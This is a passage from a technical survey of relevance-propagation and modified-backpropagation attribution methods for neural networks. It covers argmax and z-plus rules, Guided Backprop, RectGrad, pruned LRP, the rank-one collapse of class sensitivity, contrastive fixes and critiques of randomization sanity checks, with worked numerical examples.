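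Huber and colleagues explained agents that play Atari games, whose networks have three convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones. They used argmax only for the two steps between convolutional layers. They used z-plus for the fully connected layers and for the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the pixels, where argmax would have highlighted only a few scattered points. Argmax therefore selects the areas of the screen that receive credit, and z-plus distributes that credit among the pixels inside them.

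Their motive was readability. Research on how people explain things to one another suggests that they prefer a few selected causes to a complete list. Huber and colleagues compared the argmax maps with pure z-plus maps by eye, on screens from three games:

- **Enduro**, a driving game: z-plus highlighted the cars and the edge of the road, and argmax only the cars just ahead of the player.
- **Space Invaders**: z-plus highlighted most of the aliens and all the obstacles that shelter the player. Argmax highlighted the outer aliens, which are the ones the player can hit.
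- **MsPacman**: z-plus covered much of the maze, and argmax the area around the player.

They hypothesized from the Space Invaders maps that a good strategy does not need the obstacles. An argmax map is weak evidence for this because it omits any input that is a close second at every neuron. In the example, input 2 supplies a third of the positive contributions but receives no credit. The z-plus map did highlight the obstacles, so removing them from the screen and watching the agent's choices would be a better test.

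The 2019 paper did not measure faithfulness. *Towards a Combined Local and Global Explanation Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Huber, 2024) later reported a randomization check on 1,000 Pacman states. The maps changed as more layers received random weights, so they depend on what the network has learned. But they reflected the fully connected layers too little to distinguish well between the agent's possible actions. Those layers use the z-plus rule, which often distinguishes poorly between classes.

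### Dropping negative signals

Another group of methods removes parts of the gradient as it is propagated back toward the input. These methods pass back a signal instead of relevance. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal at a neuron is the derivative of the class score with respect to the neuron's activation, and multiplying it by the activation gives a relevance score.

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in a picture activate a particular neuron. Their method, Deconvnet, sets all other activations in that neuron's layer to zero and runs the network in reverse. At each max-pooling layer, it sends the signal to the position of the original maximum, which it has stored in a "switch". It then applies ReLU to the signal and passes the result through the transposed filters of the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus applied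 ReLU on the way back because activations in the forward pass are never negative, so a valid reconstruction should not be either.

Deconvnet passes a signal back through a neuron if the signal is positive, and ordinary backpropagation does so if the neuron was active. Guided Backprop, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both conditions.

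Guided Backprop was developed for a network that used convolutions moving two positions at a time instead of pooling layers, and so had no switches. This network matched networks with pooling on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. But Deconvnet's backward pass depends on the picture only through the switches. Without them, it produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, where a neuron responds to many different patterns and no single image represents them all. Guided Backprop also gets information about the picture from the record of which neurons were active, and it worked equally well with and without switches.

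In the example layer, suppose the upper neuron sends down a signal of 1. The signal that reaches each input is then its weight: 1, 1, −1, 3 and 0. The inputs pass on the following signals to the layers below. The last row anticipates RectGrad, which adds a threshold τ:

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
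| Guided Backprop | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RectGrad (τ = 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deconvnet sends its strongest signal through input 4, whose activation is zero. That input's own relevance is therefore zero, but the neurons below it can still receive credit for a path that carried nothing. Guided Backprop blocks this path. Neither method conserves relevance. For example, multiplying Guided Backprop's signals by the activations gives 2 and 1, which sum to 3, but the output is 2.

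Springenberg and colleagues drop negative signals because these come from neurons that lower the activation being explained, but this also removes some evidence in favour of that activation. Suppose the class score is 5 − h, where h = ReLU(2 − x) and the input x is 1. Raising x lowers h and so raises the score, and the gradient for x is +1. But the signal at h is −1, so Guided Backprop drops it there and gives x no credit. Like the z-plus rule, Guided Backprop therefore misses inputs that support a class by suppressing evidence against it.

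The clean look of the maps may have little to do with the network's decision. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, group Guided Backprop, RectGrad and z-plus together as "negative filtering rules" and offer a geometric explanation. If biases are ignored, a neuron is active only when its weights match its input patch well enough to give a positive weighted sum. Adding up the weights of many active neurons, all with positive multipliers, therefore tends to reproduce the patch. These rules remove negative multipliers, which would cancel part of the resemblance. On this account, the map shows which parts of the image the active neurons respond to, which would also explain why it changes so little when the network's weights are randomized.

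Their definition requires that filtering increase the sum of activation times signal. Dropping input 3 in the example raises this sum from 2 to 3. RectGrad does not always meet this condition, because a positive threshold also removes positive terms. With terms of 2, 1 and −0.5, keeping only the first lowers the sum from 2.5 to 2.

### Dropping weak signals

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, proposed RectGrad to remove the noise in gradient maps. They attributed this noise to irrelevant features that pass through the network's ReLUs, rather than to fluctuations in the gradient itself. To support this, they trained a network on CIFAR-10 images after covering one corner of every training image with a 10 by 10 patch of random pixels. The gradient was still clearly nonzero inside the patch, although the patch carried no information about the class.

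The experiment shows that trained networks let irrelevant features through, which gives a reader who wants to see only the useful ones a reason to filter the map. It does not support the paper's conclusion that gradient maps can be untruthful. A patch can be useless for the task and still affect the network. If changing its pixels would change the class score, a nonzero gradient there accurately describes the network.

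RectGrad passes the signal G_i at neuron i only if

a_i G_i > τ

The threshold τ is the qth percentile of these products in each layer, so some signal always gets through. At the input layer, the method multiplies the signal by the pixel values and removes negative scores. When τ = 0, the result equals Guided Backprop times input, with negative scores removed. Adding a tiny positive constant to every activation turns this into Deconvnet times input, because neurons with zero activation can then exceed the threshold too.

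Kim and colleagues use an example neuron, which computes a1 + 10 a2 − 100 a3 + 1000 a4, to explain how they choose which inputs receive credit. If the activations a1 to a4 are 3, 2, 1 and 0, their contributions are 3, 20, −100 and 0. Selecting the largest activation would pick a1, which contributes little, and selecting the largest weight would pick a4, which contributes nothing. Selecting the largest absolute contribution would pick a3, which lowers the output. They select the largest signed contribution, a2, because a classifier chooses the class with the highest logit.

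The argmax rule would also pick a2 here, but in a larger layer the two methods can select different inputs. Argmax picks one input for each upper neuron separately. RectGrad compares all neurons in a layer by their estimated effect on the class score, so it may keep several inputs of one upper neuron and none of another's.

The percentile q gives only coarse control over the maps. On ImageNet pictures of a cabbage butterfly, the maps hardly changed between q = 20 and q = 80. Kim and colleagues suspect that this is because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold near zero over that range. Between 80 and 90, the maps showed the butterfly with some flowers and grass, and above 95 they showed mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used q = 98 for most of their comparisons.

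This hard cut-off makes the maps rough. To smooth them, Kim and colleagues divided the credit in max-pooling layers in proportion to activation, so this version of RectGrad combines a sparse rule with a denser one. They also set the signal to zero along the border before each padded convolution, because padding can cause strong activations there that would otherwise pass the threshold.

They replaced the highest-ranked pixels of the CIFAR-10 pictures with a constant, retrained the network, and measured its accuracy for several fractions of replaced pixels. The area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better, was 0.539 for RectGrad, 0.541 for gradient times input and 0.556 for a random ranking. When they replaced the lowest-ranked pixels instead, the area above the curve, where lower is again better, was 0.338 for RectGrad, 0.393 for DeepLIFT (the next best) and 0.444 for a random ranking.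 RectGrad was thus good at finding pixels that the classifier can do without, but barely better than gradient times input at finding those it needs most.

### Keeping neurons with a positive gradient

Selective LRP, which Jung, Han and Choi (2021) introduced in *Explaining CNN and RNN Using Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, sets a neuron's relevance to zero unless the gradient at that neuron is positive. In the example, the gradients are 1, 1, −1, 3 and 0, so LRP-0 scores of 2, 1, −1, 0 and 0 become 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Input 4 has a positive gradient, but its score was already 0. The total rises from 2 to 3, so this filter alone does not conserve relevance.

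The filter is more useful with z-plus, because it can restore some class sensitivity. Suppose a lower-layer neuron contributes 1 to neuron A, which supports the class with a weight of 1, and 3 to neuron B, which opposes it with a weight of −1. Under z-plus, B has no relevance, and the lower neuron receives positive credit through A. But its gradient is 1 − 3 = −2, meaning that raising its activation would lower the class score, so Selective LRP removes it from the map.

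Other methods sharpen the difference between classes by subtracting a map for the competing classes. Jung and colleagues argue that this can erase the object itself, because features that count for both the chosen class and the competing classes cancel out. Filtering by gradient avoids the subtraction, but a gradient describes only the effect of small changes to the picture, and a feature the network has already detected with certainty can have a gradient close to zero.

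### Pruning a share of the relevance

Pruned LRP, or PLRP, uses relevance itself as the filter. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it mainly for data such as DNA, where a reader cannot tell signal from noise by looking at the map. The user chooses a share p of the relevance to prune, and the method works down from the class score one layer at a time:

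1. Compute the relevance of every neuron in the next layer down with an ordinary LRP rule.
2. Separate the positive scores from the negative ones, and treat the negative ones by their size.
3. Within each group, add up the scores from the smallest upwards, and stop before the sum exceeds p times the group's total. The last score included is the threshold θ.
4. Set every score in the group that does not exceed θ to zero. If even the smallest score is too large to include, prune nothing.
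5. Redistribute the pruned relevance among the surviving neurons, so that the layer's total stays the same.
6. Use these scores to continue to the next layer.

The pixels are an exception and receive their relevance without pruning, because pruning in this last step would be the same as applying a threshold to the finished map.

The share p is measured in relevance rather than number of neurons, because the number of neurons that hold most of the relevance is not known in advance. This also avoids the plateau in RectGrad's percentile, since neurons with no relevance do not count towards p. Treating positive and negative relevance separately protects strong evidence against the class, which would otherwise be removed first. The value of p can differ by layer and by sign.

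In the example layer, LRP-0 gives the inputs 2, 1, −1, 0 and 0. With p = 0.35, the positive group totals 3 and can lose up to 1.05, so input 2 is dropped. The negative group totals 1 in absolute value and can lose up to 0.35, so input 3, its only member, is kept.

### Two ways to redistribute what was pruned

PLRP-λ rescales the values left in each group so that they add up to the group's former total. The positive total was 3 and only 2 is left, so input 1 rises from 2 to 3, a factor of 1.5, while input 3 stays at −1. In general, the factor λ is about 1/(1 − p).

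PLRP-M goes back one step instead. It sets the activations of the pruned neurons to zero and applies the LRP rule again. Without input 2, the contributions are 2 and −1, and their sum is 1 instead of 2. Dividing by half the original sum doubles both shares, so the upper neuron's relevance of 2 becomes 4 and −2:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
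| LRP-0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Argmax | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| PLRP-λ (p = 0.35) | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| PLRP-M (p = 0.35) | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

All four rows conserve relevance, but PLRP-λ keeps the positive and negative totals fixed separately, at 3 and −1, while PLRP-M fixes only their sum. When PLRP-M removes a supporting input, the remaining supporting inputs therefore receive more positive relevance and input 3 receives more negative relevance, even though its contribution hasn't changed.

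PLRP-M can even reverse signs. Suppose input 3 contributes −2.5 instead of −1. The neuron's output and relevance are then 0.5, and LRP-0 gives 2, 1 and −2.5. Pruning input 2 leaves contributions of 2 and −2.5, which sum to −0.5. Dividing by this negative sum flips both signs, so PLRP-M gives −2 to input 1 and 2.5 to input 3. Input 1 then appears to have lowered the output, and input 3 to have raised it. PLRP-λ keeps the original signs, giving 3 to input 1 and −2.5 to input 3.

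In a real layer, an input's score can also change sign without any denominator turning negative. An input usually feeds many neurons, and its score is the sum of the scores it receives from them. If it receives 3 from one neuron and −2 from another, its score is 1. If pruning halves the second neuron's denominator, the −2 becomes −4 and the score becomes −1. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues consider this one reason why PLRP-M performed worse than PLRP-λ in several of their tests. PLRP-λ multiplies each score by a positive number, so it can't change any signs within the layer it prunes.

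### Letting the picture set the share

A fixed p may suit one picture and not another. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues therefore propose a stopping rule based on what they call the sparsity gain:

gain = increase in sparsity / additional share of relevance pruned

Here sparsity can be any measure that increases as more scores become zero. The method removes neurons in order, starting with the least relevant, and stops when the gain falls below a chosen minimum. The gain starts high because the first neurons hold almost no relevance, and then declines. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues suggest 1 as a natural minimum.

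If sparsity is measured as the fraction of neurons with zero relevance, each removal from a layer with relevances of 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2 raises it by 0.25. The gain is this increase divided by the fraction of the layer's relevance that the removal prunes. Removing 0.2 prunes 2%, for a gain of 12.5, and removing 0.8 prunes another 8%, for a gain of 3.1. Removing 3 would prune another 30%, for a gain of 0.83, so the method stops with 10% of the relevance pruned. If the relevances were 4, 3, 2 and 1, it would prune 30%.

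With this measure, a minimum of 1 prunes every neuron whose relevance is below the layer's average. This convention is reasonable, but another measure of sparsity would put the cutoff elsewhere, so instead of choosing p, the user must choose a measure and a minimum. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues leave open how to find the best settings.

### Tests on photographs

Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues tested both versions of PLRP on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with p from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The baseline was unpruned LRP with different rules for different types of layer. They used photographs from ECSSD, whose hand-drawn masks follow each object's outline, and 3,900 from ImageNet, covering all 1,000 classes. They measured localization only on ECSSD, because ImageNet's rectangular boxes include too much background.

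Sparsity, measured by the Gini index, and localization both rose steeply as p increased towards 0.2, with larger gains for PLRP-λ than for PLRP-M. At higher values of p, localization fell as the pruning began to remove parts of the object. The gain in sparsity is expected because the method sets scores to zero. The gain in localization is more informative because the method does not use the object's outline, but it does not establish that the network ignored the background.

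Even a small p has a large effect in a deep network. VGG-16 has 15 hidden layers, and if each lost 15% of its relevance without redistribution, only about 9% would reach the pixels. Redistribution may therefore have moved most of the credit in the final map from a pruned neuron to a surviving one at some point.

Such redistribution could make a map less faithful, and the pixel-flipping test suggests that it does so slightly. Over the whole test, the class score fell slightly more slowly than under the baseline, except for PLRP-M with p below 0.3. The difference came mainly from low-ranked pixels, probably because pruning leaves many pixels with little or no relevance, so their order carries less information. At p = 0.15, removing the highest-ranked pixels lowered the score about as steeply as under the baseline.

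PLRP-λ was more robust than the baseline at every setting, and PLRP-M was more robust at most of them. This is interesting because a threshold might be expected to make maps jump when a neuron crosses it, but the result comes from only 10 pictures. The measure takes a lot of computation because it requires many slightly altered copies of each picture.

### Why not threshold the finished map?

A simpler way to get a sparse map is to hide the low scores in an ordinary one. The inventors of three of these methods considered this objection. Huber and colleagues found that keeping only the 42 highest scores of a z-plus map gave a result much like the argmax map for Space Invaders, but hid the player's position in MsPacman. They also noted that deleting scores breaks conservation, although rescaling the remaining scores would restore the total.

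Kim and colleagues thresholded the competing maps to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's, but the background noise remained. They traced the noise to irrelevant features whose gradients are small in the upper layers but grow through repeated multiplication as they propagate back to the input. At the pixels, these gradients can be as large as those of relevant features, so a threshold applied there can't separate the two.

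Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, with 4 or 32 filters, on artificial DNA sequences of 250 letters that contained known patterns. Each letter is one-hot encoded, so most inputs are zero. As p increased, the relevance generally became more concentrated on the patterns. In one sequence, PLRP-λ with p = 0.25 kept letters inside a pattern that had lower scores than some of the noise it removed elsewhere. Thresholding the finished map could not do this, because a threshold removes the lowest scores first.

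Pruning can reverse the order in which ordinary LRP ranks two inputs, because it depends on how credit reaches them. Suppose a hidden neuron with relevance 5 passes 1 to input A and 4 to other inputs, while three neurons with relevance 0.5 each pass everything to input B. Ordinary LRP gives 1 to A and 1.5 to B, so a threshold on these scores would remove A first. With p = 0.25, PLRP can prune up to 1.625 of the total relevance of 6.5, which is enough to remove all three weak neurons. PLRP-λ then gives 1.3 to A and nothing to B.

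This is an improvement if the weak neurons carry noise. But B contributed more than A in the original calculation, and a feature that affects the class score through many weak paths would disappear in the same way. The DNA sequences had known patterns to check against, but in a photograph, noise and a feature of this kind can look the same.

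## What happens when a rule is repeated through many layers

A propagation rule divides credit within one layer, but an attribution map depends on every layer, and VGG-16 has 16. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) found that when a rule passes on only positive credit, as z-plus does, the choice of class matters less with each layer, until the maps for "cat" and "dog" are practically the same.

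### How two classes end up with one map

For a given image, the z-plus rule can be written as one matrix per layer. Each column shows how one neuron in the upper layer divides its relevance among the neurons below. The entries are non-negative, and each column sums to one. Multiplying the matrix by the upper layer's relevances gives the lower layer's relevances, so the whole backward pass is a product of these matrices applied to the starting relevance.

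Suppose that every layer has two neurons and the matrix ((0.7, 0.3), (0.3, 0.7)). Each neuron then passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 30% to the other one. One class starts with credits of (1, 0) and another with (0, 1):

| Layers passed | Credits from (1, 0) | Credits from (0, 1) | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 90° |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 44° |
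| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 | 18° |
| 3 | 0.532, 0.468 | 0.468, 0.532 | 7° |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 | 1° |

Each layer multiplies the gap between the two neurons' credits by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so after five layers only about 1% of it remains. If the classes had logits of 10 and 5, the values in the first class's map would be about twice those in the second's, but heat maps usually rescale the scores, which removes that difference too.

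In the limit, every column of the product is a multiple of a single column c, so the product has rank one. Multiplying it by any starting credits gives c times a number. Choosing a different class can change only that number, which sets the scale of the map and, if negative, reverses its signs.

Sixt and colleagues treat the columns of the matrix product as arrows in their proof. Arrows without negative entries all lie in the same quadrant, and their non-negative combinations fill a cone. Adding a layer on top replaces the columns with non-negative combinations of the old ones, so the new arrows lie inside the old cone. Under the theorem's conditions, the cone keeps narrowing towards a single line. The lower layers therefore fix the range of possible maps. Each layer above them can vary the map only within a narrower range, so the last layer, which tells the classes apart, has the least influence.

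The theorem requires that the matrices have no negative entries, stay below some fixed size and approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Two columns without negative entries are orthogonal when the corresponding upper neurons give credit to no input in common. The matrix ((1, 0), (0, 1)) breaks this condition, because each neuron passes all its credit to the one directly below it and credit for the two classes never mixes.

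The theorem concerns an infinite sequence, so it does not establish whether 16 layers are enough for convergence. Sixt and colleagues estimated the speed of convergence by multiplying random matrices whose dimensions matched VGG-16's layers, treating each convolution as 1 by 1. For non-negative matrices, the columns of the product converged exponentially fast and agreed up to rounding error after seven multiplications. Setting half of the entries to zero slowed convergence only a little.

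### Missing connections and negative shares

Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions, but a single convolutional layer on a large grid does not. Two distant neurons in such a layer have no inputs in common, so their columns are orthogonal. Convolutions with overlapping patches can still mix credit across the image over several layers, but more slowly than fully connected layers do, since a 3 by 3 filter moves credit by up to one position per layer. In a 7 by 7 grid, the size in the last stage of ResNet-50, credits that start in opposite corners first meet after three layers. In a 224 by 224 grid they would need 112 layers, although pooling shortens the distance by shrinking the grid.

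A 1 by 1 convolution links a neuron only to the channels at its own position, so credit mixes among channels separately at each location. The class can still affect how much credit a location receives, but it gradually loses its influence on how that credit divides among the channels there.

Negative shares can stop the collapse. Suppose each neuron in the example passes 1.1 times its relevance to the neuron directly below and −0.1 times its relevance to the other. The columns still add up to one, but each layer now multiplies the gap by 1.2 instead of 0.4. After five layers the credits are about (1.74, −0.74) and (−0.74, 1.74), so the credits for the two classes have moved further apart.

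However, negative shares do not guarantee that the credits will depend strongly on the class. After 20 such layers, the credits would be about (19.7, −18.7) and (−18.7, 19.7). Each is nearly the negative of the other, so changing the class would change little more than the sign. Weak negative entries may also fail to counteract the positive ones. When Sixt and colleagues added weighted negative entries to their simulated matrices, the columns still converged when the weight was below about 4.

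### Tests on three networks

Sixt and colleagues then looked for the effect in a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, and in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used 200 validation images and three tests.

One test compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For one group of methods, the similarity was very close to 1, so the choice of class made almost no difference to the map. For the other group, it was between 0.4 and 0.8.

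The randomization check, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, scrambles the network's weights from the last layer downwards. It produced the same two groups, and in one of them the maps stayed similar even after the scrambling reached the convolutional layers. With z-plus, scrambling the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, as a rank-one product allows, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original map with the inverted one and kept the higher similarity.

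For the remaining test, they left the weights unchanged and replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors. They passed these vectors down through the layers and measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. This measures the collapse directly and shows in which layers it happens. In convolutional layers, they computed the similarity separately at each location, so a value of 1 does not rule out differences in how much credit each location receives. The test with a random class checks for those differences because it compares whole maps.

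All methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99:

| Method | Did random relevance vectors align? |
|---|---|
| Z-plus | Yes, among the fastest |
| Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | Yes |
| Alpha-beta (α = 5, β = 4) | Less strongly on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternNet | Yes, among the fastest |
| PatternAttribution | Yes, more slowly |
| Guided Backprop, Deconvnet, RectGrad | Yes |
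| DeepLIFT | No |
| LRP-0 | No |

Even in the six-layer network, the median similarity under the z-plus rule differed from 1 by less than a millionth, so convergence did not require a deep network. On VGG-16, the alpha-beta rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less, but its maps were noisier.

LRP-0 equals gradient times input in these networks, and the negative shares in its matrices keep the product from converging. DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it keeps separate scores for positive and negative relevance, and in linear layers each can pass into the other through the negative weights. To test this explanation, Sixt and colleagues removed the exchange, so that positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. This left two separate chains of matrices. Multiplying two matrices that have no positive entries gives a matrix with no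 negative entries, so both chains behave like z-plus, and the altered DeepLIFT did converge.

PatternNet and PatternAttribution start from the idea that a neuron's input is part signal and part noise, and that its weights partly serve to cancel the noise. Both methods therefore estimate a signal direction for each neuron from data:

a = Cw / (wᵀCw)

where w is the neuron's weight vector and C is the covariance matrix of its inputs, which records how they vary together. PatternNet passes relevance back through a instead of w, and PatternAttribution through the products of their entries. Multiplying a vector by C turns it towards the direction in which the inputs vary most. The formula does this once for every neuron, so the signal directions in a layer tend to line up. In almost all of the VGG-16 layers, the strongest direction in the resulting matrix was more than six times as strong as the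 next.

This explains PatternNet's convergence but not PatternAttribution's, because multiplying the entries by the weights can break the alignment. Sixt and colleagues found no proof that PatternAttribution converges and relied on measurements from a single set of estimated patterns. In separate tests on VGG-16, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020) also found that maps from PatternAttribution, PatternNet, Deep Taylor decomposition and a preset combination of LRP rules hardly responded to new weights in the higher layers.

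Users had missed this fault partly because, as Sixt and colleagues point out, without a correct map for comparison it is easy to assume that an odd explanation comes from the network rather than the attribution method. The usual image collections also tend to have one class of object per picture, and a map of that object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain. In some applications the fault may do little harm. For example, local, low-level features can be enough to detect Alzheimer's disease in a brain scan, and the scan contains no second object that could be confused with the brain.

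### Subtracting what the classes share

Other researchers had already noticed that the maps for different classes looked alike. In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) used the z-plus rule above the first layer to explain classifications by AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. The maps for the three most probable classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten randomly chosen classes together.

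ReLUs and max-pooling layers determine which neurons can receive relevance, and that selection is the same for every class. Gu and colleagues blamed this for the maps' insensitivity to class, but the selection does not determine how much relevance each neuron receives. LRP-0 uses the same active neurons and pooling selections, yet its maps change with the class. Sixt and colleagues also reject the explanation, and the rank-one theorem accounts for the difference between the two rules.

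The remedy was to subtract a second map for everything except the chosen class. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) had introduced it for their z-plus method in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They gave each class neuron an imaginary opposite with all its incoming weights negated, so "elephant" had a "non-elephant". Subtracting the opposite's map from the class's map and setting negative scores to zero gives the contrastive map. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the ordinary map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, while the contrastive map picked out the elephant much better.

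Contrastive LRP, the version by Gu and colleagues, uses

R = max(0, R_class − R_rest)

Contrastive layer-wise relevance propagation subtracts a relevance map for the other classes from the map for the target class. It models the other classes either by negating the target class neuron's weights or by dividing that neuron's logit equally among them. Both maps therefore start with the same total, and conservation keeps the totals equal through the layers, so neither map needs rescaling before the subtraction.

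To test the maps, they covered a 9 by 9 patch around the highest-scoring pixel with average colours and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive LRP, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive LRP, negated weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.184 | 0.448 |

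The subtraction helped on both networks, but only slightly on VGG-16, where Guided Backprop did best even though its maps hardly depend on the class. Each image has only one labelled object, and covering the most conspicuous part of that object lowers the correct class's score even if the map doesn't depend on the class, so this is a weak test of class sensitivity.

Dividing the penalty equally has its own problem. If "elephant" has a logit of 10 in a network with 1,000 classes, each other class starts with about −0.01, so a zebra standing beside the elephant counts no more than an absent teapot. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also show that the combined penalties can cancel a neuron that strongly supports the chosen class and send its credit to the wrong pixels. They start from the gradient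 of the softmax probability instead:

R_t = p_t (1 − p_t) for the chosen class t

R_n = −p_t p_n for every other class n

If the classifier assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "elephant", 0.3 to "zebra" and 0.1 to all other classes combined, the starting credits are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06, so most of the penalty now falls on "zebra". The method did poorly when the object filled the picture or took up very little of it, because the competing classes could then outweigh the chosen one.

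These repairs work on the differences that remain after the collapse. In the two-neuron example, subtracting one map from the other after five layers gives (0.010, −0.010). Setting the negative score to zero and rescaling the map then gives all the credit to the first neuron, even though only 1% of the original gap remains. After 20 layers the gap would be about 0.00000001, less than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. In a long chain, the remainder also has little variety, because it consists mainly of whichever difference fades most slowly.

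Sixt and colleagues accept that the contrastive methods increase class sensitivity but conclude that the underlying problem remains. Contrastive Excitation Backprop introduces negative shares only in the final layer, so adding more fully connected layers below that layer would make the maps insensitive to the class again. For a similar reason, using LRP-0 in the top layers and a positive rule further down is only a partial remedy.

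Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, instead compute a map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. They keep a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class has a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. In a network with randomized weights, each of k classes is about equally likely to have the score that is kept, so roughly 1 − 1/k of the map becomes blank. On VGG-19, reinitializing any layer left the map for gradient times input almost empty.

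Competition between classes passes the check, but it would not fix a fully collapsed rule. If each class's map were the same positive map multiplied by that class's logit, the class with the highest logit would win every pixel and keep its map unchanged. Scrambling the weights would usually give a different class the highest logit and leave the original class with a blank map. The method's maps would then change greatly with the weights without having located anything specific to the class.

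### What the randomization check measures

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop LRP, object to using the randomization check to rank methods. They replaced the highest-scoring patches in 1,000 ImageNet images with blurred ones and recorded how the class probability fell in three networks. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although Guided Backprop and LRP do worse in the randomization check.

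One reason lies in the similarity index. For two patches A and B, it contains the factor

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the factor almost zero. A method that returned random scores would therefore look highly sensitive to the weights, and gradient maps gain from their noise in the same way.

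The other reason is that scrambling the top of a network leaves much of it intact. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the higher layers can't either, so a faithful map should assign the grass no relevance before or after scrambling. Strong activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. If two groups of neurons are the same size, but one has activations ten times as large and its total contribution is positive, the weaker group has about a 3% chance of matching that contribution. Skip connections preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, and the part of the LRP map that passed through the skip connection hardly changed.

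They conclude that the check can show whether a map responds to the weights at all but cannot rank methods that do respond. They also doubt that it corresponds to any practical use of a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues suggest using it to find a model whose weights a software bug has reset. But in their study with 54 participants, people rejected such a model because of its wrong answers and rarely because of its maps.

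The objections weaken the good scores of gradient methods more than the bad scores of z-plus. Noise can make two maps differ for no good reason, and shared lower layers can make them somewhat alike, but neither explains why an intact network would have nearly identical maps for two classes that it separates well. The test with random relevance vectors also leaves the weights intact. Success with blurred patches doesn't contradict the collapse either, because hiding the main object lowers the correct class's probability even if the map would have been the same for another class.

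Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, add another explanation for LRP's low sensitivity. They prove limits on the alpha-beta rule's scores that do not depend on the size of the weights, unlike the corresponding limits for gradients. With β = 0 and a starting credit of 1, all scores lie between 0 and 1. This explains why new weights cannot make the scores grow without limit, but not why the pattern stays the same, since credits of (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fall within this range but are entirely different maps.

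### Why the shared map looks like the picture

The rank-one theorem does not determine what the single remaining map looks like. Zheng and colleagues address this with their alignment theory, which attributes the clean look of these maps to adding up the weights of active neurons. They prove that the map approximates the input if the network has one hidden layer, enough filters, and random weights that favour no direction. A second theorem supports extending this result to deeper networks. If the relevance arriving at a hidden layer matches that layer's activations, the map below resembles the input more closely than if the relevance is random. The proof assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long.

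Random weights nearly meet these conditions in VGG-16, but trained weights fit them less well. Consistent with this, when Zheng and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient rule with Guided Backprop, RectGrad or z-plus, one layer at a time from the top, the maps became steadily more similar to the input image. The similarity was greater with random weights than with trained ones. On this account, scrambling the top layers changes the maps little because random weights align the relevance with the activations at least as well as trained weights do.

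To test their theory against the rank-one account, Zheng and colleagues removed weights instead of scrambling them. They kept only 0.25% of the inputs in VGG-16's fully connected layers and only the first row and column of each filter in its convolutional layers. The example maps lost much of their content, far more than after scrambling. They argue that the rank-one account predicts no change, whatever happens to the top weights, while alignment fails when too few weight vectors remain to reproduce the input.

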